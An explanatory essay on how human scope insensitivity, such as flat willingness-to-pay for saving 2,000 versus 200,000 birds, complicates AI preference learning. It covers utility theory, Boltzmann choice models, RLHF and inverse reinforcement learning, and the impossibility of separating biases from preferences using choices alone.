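# What preference learners should infer about AI objectives from human scope insensitivity

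## Diminishing valuations and machines that learn preferences

Scope insensitivity is the human tendency to place a value on a benefit that grows far less than in proportion to the benefit's size. In a well-known study, *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) asked separate groups what they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. Their answers averaged $80 for saving 2,000 birds a year, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. An AI system that infers its objectives from human choices has to interpret such figures. People may care hardly more about 200,000 birds than about 2,000, or they may care more but give answers that don't show it.

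### Utility and the ways it can flatten

*Utility* is a number that stands for how strongly a person prefers an outcome. Most contemporary decision theorists use the word this way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, though the philosopher John Broome uses it for how good the outcome objectively is. The *expected utility* of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

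The sizes of these numbers matter as well as their order. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.6, and someone gives getting wet a utility of 0, carrying an umbrella 5, and walking dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella is then worth 5 and leaving it at home 4. If the utilities were instead 2, 4 and 8, in the same order, taking the umbrella would be worth 4 and leaving it at home 4.4. So the fact that people would rather save 200,000 birds than 2,000 is not enough, on its own, for a machine to choose between a safe rescue plan and a risky one.

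Decision theorists usually measure the gaps between utilities with gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If she is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok is three quarters of the way up her utility scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

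A good has *diminishing marginal utility* when each further unit of it adds less utility than the one before. Bernoulli argued in 1738 that money works like this. He thought it made sense for a rich man, but not a pauper, to pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of winning 20,000. We reach much the same conclusion if we assume that utility is the logarithm of wealth. Someone with 10,000 ducats who buys the ticket ends up with either 1,000 or 21,000. That prospect is worth only as much to her as having about 4,600 ducats for certain, so she should keep her money. Someone with a million ends up with either 991,000 or 1,011,000, which is worth about 1,000,950 for certain, so he should buy the ticket.

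Diminishing is not the same as stopping. A *bounded* utility function has a ceiling that no amount of the good can exceed, and many functions that flatten have no ceiling at all. The logarithm has none. The function 1 − e^(−n/K) has one at 1, and the constant K sets how quickly it gets close. With n as the number of birds saved and K at 10,000, the two compare as follows:

| Birds saved (n) | log₁₀(1 + n) | 1 − e^(−n/10,000) |
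|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3.30 | 0.18 |
| 20,000 | 4.30 | 0.86 |
| 200,000 | 5.30 | 1.00 (just under) |
| 2,000,000 | 6.30 | 1.00 (just under) |

The logarithm rises by 1 with every tenfold increase in the number of birds saved, without limit, while the bounded function adds practically nothing after 200,000 birds. Suppose a rescuer can either save some birds for certain or toss a coin to save a larger number, saving none if she loses. With the logarithm, she would give up a sure 2,000 birds for the toss if it could save more than about 4 million. With the bounded function, she would never give up a sure 20,000, because the toss is worth at most 0.5 and the sure rescue is worth 0.86. Data that stop at 200,000 birds may fit a bounded and an unbounded function about equally well, even though the two can assign very different values to saving 200 million.

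These examples also involve *risk aversion in a quantity*, which means preferring a sure amount of something to a gamble with the same average amount, such as 100 birds for certain over a coin toss between 200 and none. For someone who maximises expected utility, risk aversion in birds and diminishing marginal utility of birds both mean that the utility function is concave, which is convenient for theorists but also causes confusion.

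### Payments, judgments and gambles

What people will pay for an outcome, how good they think it is and how they treat risk are different things, and a flat curve in one need not mean a flat curve in the others.

Payments depend on the payer's income as well as on how good the payer thinks the outcome is. If saving 2,000 birds is worth $80, then in strict proportion saving 200,000 is worth $8,000, which few households would pay. But income limits can't explain why the average payment was below $100, and Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions*, reject the income explanation because the sums are too small. They interpret the payments as expressions of an attitude on a dollar scale. In their account, respondents picture something like one exhausted bird with oil-soaked feathers, and their feeling about that image determines the amount, whatever the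 number of birds.

Dollar answers can also change when the judgment behind them does not. Kahneman and Schkade, with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, gave mock jurors cases in which a company had harmed a customer. Jurors awarded more in punitive damages when the company was large, but its size had no effect on how outrageous they found its behaviour or how severely they wanted to punish it. Payments still seem to put causes in roughly the right order. When Kahneman and Ritov had people evaluate 37 public issues, the ranking by average payment correlated at 0.76 with the ranking by importance and at 0.84 with the ranking by political support. A machine that has to weigh risky plans also needs the distances between causes, and it is much less clear whether payments carry that information.

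People's judgments of how good outcomes are can also differ from their preferences between gambles. Someone might hold that saving 200 people is exactly twice as good as saving 100, and still prefer a sure rescue of 100 to a coin toss between 200 and none, because she dreads saving nobody. A learner would infer a concave utility curve from her choices between gambles, but a straight line from her answers about how good the outcomes are. Both sets of responses would be sincere, and the learner would still have to decide which curve to use.

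### Money and lives

Hardly anyone thinks it is a mistake to value extra money less as one gets richer. A person spends her first thousand on food and rent and her hundredth thousand on things she wants less, so the later money does less for her. An AI that treated this as an error, and managed savings as if every ducat counted the same, would buy Bernoulli's ticket for the woman with 10,000 ducats and leave her with 1,000 half the time.

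Lives don't obviously work this way. The 200,000th person rescued has as much to lose as the first, and her life is worth no less to her because strangers are also safe. Extra money can reasonably be worth less to someone who has already met her more pressing wants, but each life belongs to a different person. There may be other reasons for the value of saving lives to diminish. For example, an onlooker might care more about a flock's survival than about each duck in it, and then the first few thousand birds would matter more than the rest. But someone who thinks the value of saving lives really does diminish has to supply a reason of that sort, because the reason for money doesn't simply carry over.

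The bird survey mixes the two cases because people pay for birds with money. If payments stay flat as the number of birds grows, the cause could be how people value the birds, how they value the money, or how they pick a number when a stranger asks for one.

### How a preference learner works

A *preference learner* is an AI system that infers what to pursue from human choices, ratings or statements. It models what the person wants as a numerical *reward function* and how the person turns wants into choices, including any errors, as a *planner*. The learner assumes a planner and looks for the reward function that would have made the observed choices likely.

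The most common planner in this field is probably the Boltzmann model, which takes its name from a formula in physics. The chance that a person picks option c is

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

where r(c) is the reward of option c, the sum runs over every option available, and β measures how reliably the person picks what is best by her own lights. Better options are exponentially more likely. If β is 1 and two options differ in reward by 1, the person picks the better one 73% of the time; a gap of 2 raises that to 88%, and a gap of 5 to 99%. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows without limit she always picks the best.

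*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows that much human behaviour can be treated as a choice among the things the person could have done. Someone who demonstrates a task has chosen that demonstration over the others she could have given, and someone who switches a robot off has chosen that over letting it carry on. By the same logic, a respondent who writes "$25" on a survey has chosen that amount over every other amount. The learner starts with a probability for each candidate reward function, multiplies it by the probability of the observed choice under that candidate, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

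Two families of methods rest on this idea. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from people's behavior, typically demonstrations. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of outputs, such as two answers from a chatbot. Developers fit a reward function to the comparisons, then train the system to score well on it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that for pairs, the Boltzmann formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues point out that both families assume a reward or utility function describes human preferences well.

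Suppose such a learner is comparing two candidate reward functions for saving birds. The linear one extrapolates from $80 for 2,000 birds, so each bird is worth 4 cents and 200,000 birds are worth $8,000. The flat one values 200,000 birds at $88. If someone declines to pay $100 to save the 200,000 birds, and β is 0.01 per dollar, the flat function gives this refusal a probability of 53%. The linear function gives it about 5 in 10³⁵, because it implies the person passed up $7,900 of value, and a Boltzmann chooser almost never makes a mistake that large. This single answer all but rules out the linear function, almost regardless of how plausible the learner found it beforehand. The calculation doesn't allow for the possibility that the person never took in the figure 200,000.

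If scope insensitivity is an error, the Boltzmann model describes it poorly, because the model permits only random errors that become rarer as the stakes rise, while scope insensitivity gets worse.

Lowering β doesn't help much with the birds, although *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) finds that setting β too high is particularly harmful and that a model that estimates β from the data can approximate many known systematic biases. For the linear candidate to give the refusal even a 10% chance, β has to drop to about 0.0003 per dollar, and a person that erratic would agree to pay $1,000 for nothing 43% of the time. Assuming that the person is still learning what she wants doesn't help either. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) combines Boltzmann choice with a person whose estimate of her own reward approaches the truth over time,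 but people's feel for large numbers may never improve in that way.

The Boltzmann model also gives each option a single reward, regardless of the alternatives, but people's valuations can change with what they are comparing. Kahneman and colleagues asked museum visitors to rate the importance of two problems, damage to coral reefs and a cancer that was becoming more common among the elderly. In ratings given before visitors saw the other problem, the reefs scored higher, 3.78 to 3.24. In ratings given after they had seen both, the cancer scored higher, 4.26 to 3.62. A learner would infer a different order of priorities depending on how the questioner arranged the questions.

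A wrong planner may matter a lot. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that very mild errors in the model of human behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues that if the Boltzmann model can't explain what people do even when the reward is known, the correct reward can't be inferred from behaviour alone. Engineers could write known biases into the planner, but, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, they may leave out important ones. They could also have the system learn the biases together with the preferences, but Armstrong and Mindermann have shown that favouring simple explanations is not enough to distinguish biases from preferences.

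### What the learner could conclude

Suppose an AI must choose between saving 2,000 birds for certain and taking a 5% chance of saving 200,000. It could use the survey's averages as the measure of what people want. The sure rescue is then worth $80 and the gamble $4.40, so the AI chooses the sure rescue. It could instead correct the averages, on the grounds that people care about each bird but lose track of the numbers. The gamble saves 10,000 birds on average, five times as many as the sure rescue, so the AI chooses the gamble.

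The AI could also treat the payments as evidence about something else, such as how much the picture of a drowning bird moves people, or what they regard as a decent donation. On that reading, the survey shows that people want somebody to cover the ponds, but not how they value 200,000 birds compared with 2,000, which the AI would have to learn some other way. Or it could give each of these readings some probability, and either look for a plan that is acceptable under all of them or ask the people concerned before it does anything it can't undo.

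## What surveys and experiments on saving lives measure

Desvousges and colleagues collected their bird figures for a legal dispute over an oil spill. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska. The same year, an American appeals court widened governments' right to claim damages for lost *nonuse value*, which the Congressional Research Service's *Natural Resources* defines as the value people place on certain things simply because they exist. No market puts a price on this value for a seabird, so economists estimate it by *contingent valuation*, describing a programme in a survey and asking people what they would pay for it. Exxon stood to lose a great deal if such estimates counted as damages, so it paid the team at the Research Triangle Institute in North Carolina to test the method.

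### The bird survey

Recruiters stopped 1,205 adults in two Atlanta-area shopping malls, well away from the Central Flyway, the migration route where the birds were dying. The questionnaire described ponds of waste oil and a proposed rule that the owners cover them with wire nets. Oil companies would pass the cost on in higher prices, and respondents wrote down the most their household would pay each year. About 400 people received each version, and nobody answered more than one, so it is slightly misleading to say that people will pay as much for 2,000 birds as for 200,000.

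Respondents saw percentages as well as numbers. The flyway has 8.5 million waterfowl, and the questionnaire described 2,000 deaths as much less than 1% of them, 20,000 as less than 1%, and 200,000 as about 2%. The team included these percentages because people in earlier focus groups had often calculated them on their own. More precisely, the shares are 0.02%, 0.2% and 2.4%, which grow a hundredfold, as the numbers of birds do, but the wording hides most of that growth. Someone who went by the percentages had little reason to think 20,000 deaths much worse than 2,000, which is probably the most serious weakness of the design.

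The median answer was $25 in all three groups. The averages have wide margins of error because individual answers ranged from nothing to more than $1,000. The average was $8 higher for the largest programme than for the smallest, with a standard error of about $15, so the true difference could plausibly be anything from a drop of about $20 to a rise of nearly $40. The extra birds could therefore have some value, but not enough to double the average answer, let alone increase it a hundredfold, as strict proportion would require.

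Trial runs of the questionnaire had shown that people easily answer a different question from the one asked. Several participants worried about children falling into the ponds, so the team added that the ponds were in remote areas. Many also estimated what the programme would cost instead of what it was worth to them. The team added a sentence to discourage this, though it's hard to know how well it worked.

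A companion survey of 1,607 people concerned oil spills. Some considered local response centres that would prevent 90% of the damage from spills under 50,000 gallons. Others considered the same centres plus regional ones that would prevent 75% of the damage from larger spills. The second group did not offer more. The form of the question mattered far more than the size of the programme. When asked whether they would pay $1,000 a year, 34% of people agreed, but only 3% gave a figure of $1,000 or more when asked to name their own.

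### Refugee camps and diseases

In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996) kept the number of lives saved fixed and varied the number of people in danger. They borrowed the idea from research on the senses, where the same added light is harder to notice in a bright room than in a dark one, and called the corresponding effect for lives *psychophysical numbing*.

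In their first study, 54 students imagined being officials of a small developing country who had to compare programmes of about equal cost. Two of the programmes would each bring clean water to Rwandan refugees and save 4,500 of them from cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 and the other in a camp of 250,000. At first the students compared each water programme only with a road programme and a jobs programme, on a scale from −6 (a strong preference against the water) to 6 (a strong preference for it). The programme for the small camp averaged 0.45 and the one for the large camp −0.20. When the researchers then asked directly which camp was the better place to save the lives, 44% chose the small camp, 42% had no preference and 14% chose the large one.

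In the second study, researchers asked 162 students about a plane that could purify enough water to keep about 1,500 people alive each day. The water would meet 45% of the need in a small camp and 2% in a large one. The researchers excluded students who thought the plane would save more people in the small camp. The remaining students rated the benefit an average of 6.46 out of 8 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones. The students would send the plane to the small camps 93% of the time and to the large camps 59%.

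The last study put 165 students in charge of a charity with $10 million to give. They had to state the smallest number of lives that a new treatment must save each year to deserve the money. One disease killed 15,000 people a year, another 160,000 and a third 290,000, each described on its own page. About 65% of the students required more lives saved when the disease killed more people. Their median requirement rose from 9,000 lives to 60,000 and then to 100,000. Another 28% set the same number for all three diseases, and their median was 100.

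The same students then saw the three treatments together, with the expected results of each. The treatment for the smallest disease would save 10,000 people, or 67% of the victims, and the treatment for the largest would save 20,000, or 7%. This time, more than 60% of the students ranked the treatments by the number of lives saved, and 16% by the proportion of victims saved.

A preference learner could in principle explain the bird payments with a very flat utility function of the number saved, but no function of that number can reproduce the camp ratings, because the number was the same in both camps. The students were responding to the people who would not get help. Jenni and Loewenstein likewise concluded from two studies that people spend more to save a known victim than a statistical one mainly because a high proportion of those at risk can be saved when the victim is known. *Compassion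 fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* reviews evidence that compassion levels off quickly as victims multiply and in some cases declines.

### Feeling and calculation

In *Music, pandas, and muggers* (2004), Christopher Hsee and Yuval Rottenstreich argue that people value things in two ways. When people go by feeling, they notice whether there is anything to save but hardly notice how much, so the value they assign is nearly a step function of quantity. When they calculate, the value they assign keeps rising with quantity.

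One of their experiments asked students at the University of Chicago how much they would donate to rescue endangered pandas. Some students saw a picture of each panda, and others saw only a dot. For one panda, the average was $19.49 with a picture and $11.67 with a dot. For four pandas, the average was about the same with pictures but higher with dots. The students who saw four pictures presumably still placed some value on saving the additional three pandas.

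*Affect as an Ordinal System of Utility Assessment* suggests why feeling fails here. Its experiments indicate that feelings rank options better than they measure the distances between them. A person may reliably feel that a panda matters more than a parking space without having any feeling that corresponds to "four times as much".

An article from the British Academy attributes the insensitivity to experience instead. Most deadly events kill few people, so if people judge a death toll by comparing it with others they have heard of, going from 5 deaths to 50 moves an event past many others, while going from 5,000 to 50,000 moves it past very few. On this model, people in countries with different histories of disaster should differ in how strongly they respond to increases in a death toll, even if they care equally about human life.

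### What could make the answers flat

Kahneman and colleagues' explanation is that people react to a picture of one typical victim, but several other explanations are possible. People may give money for the satisfaction of having done something good, and one good deed may provide most of that satisfaction. They may doubt that the larger programme would save as many lives as its sponsors claim, or they may have too little money to pay proportionally more for it. They may also actually care less about each additional life.

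Two tests help to tell these apart. In *separate evaluation* each person judges one option, as in the bird survey. In *joint evaluation* each person sees several options side by side, so that the difference in size is hard to miss. The *adding-up test* compares the price of a whole programme with the prices of its parts. The explanations lead us to expect different results:

| Why the answers are flat | Effect of seeing both sizes | Adding-up test |
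|---|---|---|
| A mental picture of one victim | The larger programme gains value | The parts cost more than the whole |
| Moral satisfaction from giving | The larger programme may gain value | The parts cost more than the whole |
| Doubt about the larger programme | Little change | The sums match, if we count what people expect to get |
| Limits on income | Little change | The sums match, after an adjustment for income |
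| Real diminishing concern | Little change | The sums match |

Income can't explain payments this small, and in the main statistical model household income had no significant effect on what people would pay for the birds. The students who rated the benefit of a plane weren't spending their own money.

Doubt that the aid would work is a better explanation in principle, since someone could reasonably fear that a little water would cause a riot in a huge camp, or that the people it saved would soon catch cholera again. But only one student in the first study mentioned riots, and seven mentioned infection, several of them as a reason to help the large camp. The plane study also varied the chance that the equipment would work. Cutting it from 100% to 60% lowered the average rating by 0.34, while moving from a small camp to a large one lowered it by 1.92. If doubt explained the lower ratings for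 large camps, it would have to be far more severe than an explicit 40% chance of complete failure, or affect the ratings in some other way. In the bird survey, people who thought that covering the ponds would make no significant difference to the waterfowl population offered about as much as everyone else.

Respondents' habit of guessing costs deserves more attention than it usually gets. All three groups in the bird survey considered the same nets over the same ponds, so anyone who offered a fair share of the cost had no reason to offer more when more birds would be saved. Offers would then stay flat even if people cared about the number of birds. Guessing costs explains less of the oil spill results, because the larger programme had more response centres and people still didn't offer more for it.

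Mental pictures and moral satisfaction are harder to separate, as a commenter on the forum post *Scope insensitivity* points out. When Kahneman and colleagues compared rankings of 37 public causes, the average payment correlated at 0.84 with the satisfaction that people expected from contributing. But expected satisfaction correlated just as strongly with ratings of importance and political support, so it may be one more sign of how people feel about a cause. Moral satisfaction from giving can't fully explain scope insensitivity, because people also underreact to large numbers when no giving is involved. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged the size of past wars by their death tolls and rated a war with ten times the deaths as only about twice as large.

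### Could the concern really diminish?

This reading depends on what people care about. Suppose they care about the flock as a whole, and each bird matters less the more birds there are. Utility might then be the logarithm of the flock's size. Losing 200,000 of the flock's 8.5 million birds is a small change, and a smooth curve is almost straight over small changes. By this measure, losing 200,000 birds is about 101 times as bad as losing 2,000. If people care about the flock in this way, their payments should therefore rise almost in proportion to the number of birds saved.

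Real diminishing concern could explain the survey's answers only if the count restarted at zero with each programme, so that the first 2,000 birds it saved were worth $80 and the next 198,000 were worth $8. That looks more like an attitude to taking part than an attitude to birds, though someone could defend it by regarding saving some birds as a duty and saving more as optional.

One result of the plane study also fits poorly with diminishing concern. If each additional life saved matters less, aid should seem less valuable in a camp where other countries have already met most of the need. But the students rated the aid slightly higher there, 5.73 versus 5.27. They seem to have liked bringing a problem close to its end, although they were about equally willing to send the plane in both cases.

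Joint evaluation also counts against this reading, though not decisively. In the sample, 65% of students set higher requirements for bigger diseases, but only 16% ranked treatments by proportion, so many of the 65% must have ranked by the number of lives once they saw the results together. But the ranking task also stated how many lives each treatment would save, which students had to fill in themselves in the earlier task, so we can't attribute the whole change to the side-by-side layout. And 44% of the students in the first study still preferred the small camp when asked directly.

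Joint evaluation is also hard to interpret. Showing someone two numbers may help her notice something she cares about, or it may lead her to think that a sensible person would give more for the bigger one. As the previous section described, museum visitors preferred coral reefs when they rated the causes separately and cancer victims when they rated both together. This shows that comparison changes people's answers, but it would take a further argument to show that the new answers are better.

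### The adding-up test

The adding-up test avoids this suggestion, because each person still answers only one question. Suppose one group says what it would pay to save 200,000 birds, and a second group says what it would pay to save 2,000. A third group learns that nets already protect the first 2,000 and says what it would pay to protect the other 198,000. If people have stable preferences, the first amount should equal the sum of the other two. This holds even if their concern diminishes steeply, because the third group knows the first 2,000 birds are safe when it values the rest. In the survey, the average was $80 for 2,000 birds and $88 for 200,000, so if diminishing concern explains those answers, the third group should offer $8.

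If people are responding to a mental image of an oil-soaked bird, the third group will imagine one too and offer about $80. The offers for the parts would then add up to about $160, while the offer for the whole would still be $88. Someone who pays for the satisfaction of helping would behave in much the same way.

The test needs a correction for income, because a person who had really bought the first part would have less money left for the second. The correction is tiny for payments below $100, but it would matter more for programmes that cost a household thousands.

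Many surveys can't supply the comparison because it requires a third group. The oil-spill survey had prices for the local centres alone and for the local and regional centres together, but nobody valued the regional centres on the assumption that the local ones already existed. The survey can therefore show that people did not pay more for the larger programme, but not whether they had a stable reason.

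If people's answers failed the test, that would be strong evidence that their payments don't come from a fixed utility function of the number of birds. Passing would show only that the answers are consistent with each other, because a person can value things consistently and still change her mind after thinking longer.

### The dispute over scope tests

Defenders of contingent valuation deny that flat answers are typical. Kahneman and colleagues report that Richard Carson and Robert Mitchell, who helped develop the method, attribute such results to poor technique. Carson and others hold that in many well-designed surveys people will pay more for a larger benefit, though often less than proportionally more. Other defenders accept some of the flat results and explain them with ordinary economics. Once a town has one clean lake for swimming, a second is partly a substitute, so people can sensibly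 pay less for it.

These critics can fault the bird survey for its vague percentages, for having respondents fill in the form during a shopping trip, and for asking them to invent a figure. A panel of experts that advised the US government in 1993 recommended yes-or-no questions, like those in a referendum. The objection about invented figures is weaker against the oil-spill survey, because half its respondents answered yes-or-no questions and they weren't willing to pay more for the larger programme either. Exxon paid for the bird survey. Kevin Boyle, one of its researchers, writes that the company put no pressure on the team, though William Desvousges recalls that their proposals answered a list of research ideas from Exxon. Economists on the other side worked for governments that wanted damages.

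The same panel required surveys to pass a *scope test*, in which separate groups must give higher values to greater harm before the results can count. In a foreword to the 2010 edition of Desvousges and colleagues' monograph, Boyle says it was still difficult to establish whether surveys respond to scope. He also thinks separate groups face an unusually hard task because, unlike shoppers in a market, they can't see the alternatives. He cites work in which people who chose among several levels of a benefit showed more sensitivity than people in a parallel survey with a single level. But he warns that surveys with several levels may overstate what people would really pay by even more than surveys with one.

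Passing a scope test may tell a preference learner less than either side suggests. The test requires only that the amount people offer rises by too much to be chance, not that it rises in proportion to the number saved. With as many respondents as the bird survey and the same spread of answers, a rise from about $80 to about $120 would usually have been enough, so a survey could pass if people offered 50% more for a hundred times as many birds. Carson may be right that people notice size when somebody describes it clearly, but they could do so without valuing lives in proportion to their number.

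### What a learner can take from the answers

We can compare these results by assuming that people's responses grow as n^p, where n is the number of lives. If p is 1, responses grow in proportion to n, and if p is 0, n makes no difference. The average payments for 2,000 and 200,000 birds give a p of about 0.02. In the experiment on wars that Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues cite, p was 0.32 when people saw the total number of deaths and 0.99 when they saw the same total as deaths per day. A learner given only the daily figures would infer that people judge losses of life almost exactly in proportion to the number of deaths, while one given only the totals would infer that people are far less sensitive to that number.

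The charity experiment raises the same difficulty in dollars. A student who wants at least 9,000 lives saved for $10 million implicitly accepts paying up to about $1,100 a life. For the largest disease, the median requirement was 100,000 lives, which implies $100 a life. Among students who gave the same answer for every disease, the median was 100 lives, or $100,000 a life. These figures aren't strictly prices, because some students may have been guessing what $10 million normally achieves. But a learner that treats the requirements as choices has to account for figures that differ by a factor of a thousand.

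A preference learner could average a person's answers across question formats, but the average would depend mainly on which questions the researchers happened to ask. It would do better to treat the format as part of the evidence, including whether the person saw one option or several, a total or a daily rate, a picture or a dot, and whether she knew how many others were in danger. The learner could then predict fairly well how her answers will change from one format to the next. However, even a better model of the formats would not determine which of those answers to act on when choosing a rescue plan.

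## Why choices alone cannot separate a bias from a preference

At least three simple models fit the bird payments about equally well but give vastly different values for a larger rescue. The fits below are only illustrative, because three averages with wide margins of error can't determine a curve.

### Three readings of the payments

On the capped reading, people value their own contribution to saving birds, and that value has an upper limit. A household pays 88(1 − e^(−n/834)) dollars to save n birds, which comes to $80 for 2,000 birds and practically the full $88 for more than 10,000.

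On the logarithmic reading, the value of the contribution keeps rising, but slowly. The household pays 80 + 4·log₁₀(n/2,000) dollars, so every tenfold increase in n adds $4.

On the linear reading, the respondent values every bird at 4 cents, but her planner compresses numbers. She responds to n birds as if there were 2,000·(n/2,000)^0.0207. 200,000 birds therefore seem like 2,200 to her, which come to $88 at 4 cents each.

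| Birds saved | Survey average | Capped | Logarithmic | Linear with compression | Actual value on the linear reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $80 | $80 | $80 | $80 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $88 | $84 | $84 | $800 |
| 200,000 | $88 | $88 | $88 | $88 | $8,000 |
| 1 billion | none | $88 | $103 | $105 | $40 million |

If researchers asked a new group about a billion birds, they should expect an average answer of $88, $103 or $105, depending on the model. With groups the size of the survey's, the new answers would barely distinguish the $88 model from the other two. Distinguishing $103 from $105 would take something like 100,000 people per group.

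Even a survey that large would settle little, because a person who values every bird equally could produce each curve exactly if their planner compressed the number of birds. Suppose the planner turns n birds into 2,000 + 100·log₁₀(n/2,000) birds. A person who values every bird at 4 cents will then pay exactly what the logarithmic formula predicts for every n. A different compression reproduces the capped formula.

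The difference between the readings matters when an AI has to act on one. Suppose it can save 200,000 birds for certain or take a 1% chance of saving a billion. On the capped reading, the sure rescue is worth $88 and the gamble 88 cents. On the logarithmic reading, they are worth $88 and $1.03, so the AI takes the sure rescue on both readings. On the linear reading, they are worth $8,000 and $400,000, so it gambles. The logarithm has no ceiling, but it grows so slowly that a 50% chance of saving more birds would beat the sure rescue only if it could save more than about 2 × 10²⁷ of them.

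The linear reading is also consistent with many different values for a bird. The 4-cent figure assumes that people judge 2,000 birds correctly. If they judge only a single bird correctly and compress every larger number by the same rule, the same payments imply that a bird is worth $68 and a billion birds $68 billion. The survey gives no evidence for one assumption over the other.

### Concern for the total number of birds

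The capped and logarithmic formulas describe the value of what the respondent's own money saves. The previous section showed that concern for the whole flock can't explain the payments if utility is the logarithm of the number of birds alive. Other concave functions of that number can't explain them either.

Let u(N) be the utility of having N birds alive, and let T be the number alive if none die in the ponds. Preventing n deaths is then worth u(T) − u(T − n). Suppose the 200,000 birds die in 100 successive batches of 2,000. Losing the first batch lowers utility by u(T) − u(T − 2,000), which is what the smaller programme is worth. If u is concave, losing each later batch lowers utility by at least as much, because each bird matters at least as much when fewer are alive. Preventing all 200,000 deaths is therefore worth at least 100 times as much as preventing 2,000. If the smaller programme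 is worth $80, the larger one is worth at least $8,000.

An upper bound on value makes the mismatch worse. Under the function 1 − e^(−N/1,000,000), the value of the 8.5 million birds in the flyway is already very close to the maximum. Saving 200,000 of them is worth 111 times as much as saving 2,000.

The ratio can fall below 100 if we start from the flock that would survive without any nets and treat the programmes as adding 2,000 or 200,000 birds to it, but with a logarithm it is still about 99. To bring it down to 1.1, utility has to level off within a few thousand birds of the current flock, and that has absurd consequences. If we apply the constant of 834 from the capped formula to the whole flock, every loss of 834 birds multiplies the value of one more bird by about 2.7. After a loss of 200,000 birds, each bird would be worth about 10¹⁰⁴ times as much as before, so a person with this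 utility function would give up almost anything to prevent one bad winter.

The argument might not apply to a function that isn't concave. For example, someone who cares only whether the species survives would see little difference between the two programmes, but she would also have little reason to pay $80 for either.

The flatness must therefore come from something that starts from zero with each question. It could be the value people place on their own contribution, or how they judge size and turn that judgement into dollars.

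### The same argument about money

The economics of risk has a close parallel. Rabin (2000) proved in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* that if people maximise the expected utility of their wealth, even mild caution about small bets implies absurd caution about large ones.

Suppose a woman would refuse a coin toss that loses her $100 or wins her $110, whatever her wealth. Call the utility of her last $100 r. Because she refuses, the next $110 is worth at most r to her. She would also refuse if she were $110 richer, so the following $110 is worth at most (10/11)r, the $110 after that at most (10/11)²r, and so on. Even an endless series of such gains is worth at most 11r in total.

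Each $100 loss lowers her utility more as she gets poorer. The first two lower it by at least r each, the next two by at least 1.1r each, and the two after that by at least 1.21r each. Ten such losses lower it by at least 12.2r in total, more than all possible gains could raise it. So she must refuse any coin toss that could lose her $1,000, even if she could win a billion.

Hardly anyone would refuse that bet. If many people refuse the small one, diminishing marginal utility of total wealth can't explain why, just as diminishing concern for the total number of birds can't explain the survey answers.

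Economists disagree about the reason. Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, a paper with the same main title as Rabin's, recounts Cox and Sadiraj's reply that the problem arises for utility of wealth but not for utility of income. If the woman evaluates the $100 and the $110 as changes in her income, her refusals at every level of wealth all concern the same short stretch of the curve, so they can't be combined to draw conclusions about the rest of it. Some decision theorists answer that evaluating changes from one's current position already departs from expected utility theory. Rabin suspects the reason is loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. Changing the theory isn't enough by itself, because Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, show that similar arguments apply to a broad range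 of alternatives to expected utility.

If people really do evaluate changes, a preference learner faces the same question about money. It could treat the woman's special dislike of losing $100 as a preference she wants it to respect, or as a mistake that costs her money whenever she turns down a favourable bet.

### Any behaviour fits any reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that even far more data on people's choices would not be enough for a learner to tell a bias from a preference.

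In this setup, the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, so observing her further would add nothing. This complete description of her behaviour is called her *policy*. A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with the person if the planner turns that reward function into her policy.

Any reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores it and always returns the person's actual policy, and the pair will predict everything she does. This is true of a reward function that values birds in proportion to their number, one that values only the first thousand, and one that values dead birds.

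Inverse reinforcement learning has other ambiguities, but they are less troublesome. If we double every reward, or add the same amount to each, the best policy stays the same, so it doesn't matter which version the learner finds. If two reward functions lead to the same behaviour in one environment but different behaviour in another, the learner can tell them apart by watching an optimal person in more environments. But when the person may be making mistakes of an unknown kind, watching them in more environments doesn't necessarily help.

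The learner's ignorance could lead it to perform badly. *Regret* is how far a policy falls short of the best possible one, measured by the true reward function. Everitt and colleagues proved that whatever policy a learner follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest regret possible. The person's behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function, so the learner can't rule out that one.

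### Why simplicity does not help

A planner that ignores what the person wants looks like a cheat, and we might expect a preference for simple explanations to rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running the planner on the reward function produces the person's policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But several absurd pairs come close to this minimum, because each consists of the policy and a few more lines of code:

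- The person wants nothing at all, and behaves as she does regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what she does. Each action she takes earns her 1, every other action earns 0, and she always picks the best.
- Each action she takes earns her −1, every other action earns 0, and she always picks the worst.

We can also reverse any sensible explanation by multiplying the reward function by −1 and making the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives. The two changes cancel out, so the behaviour is the same and the program is hardly any longer. A learner therefore can't use simplicity to tell whether someone who pays $88 to save birds likes them, or hates them and is very bad at harming them.

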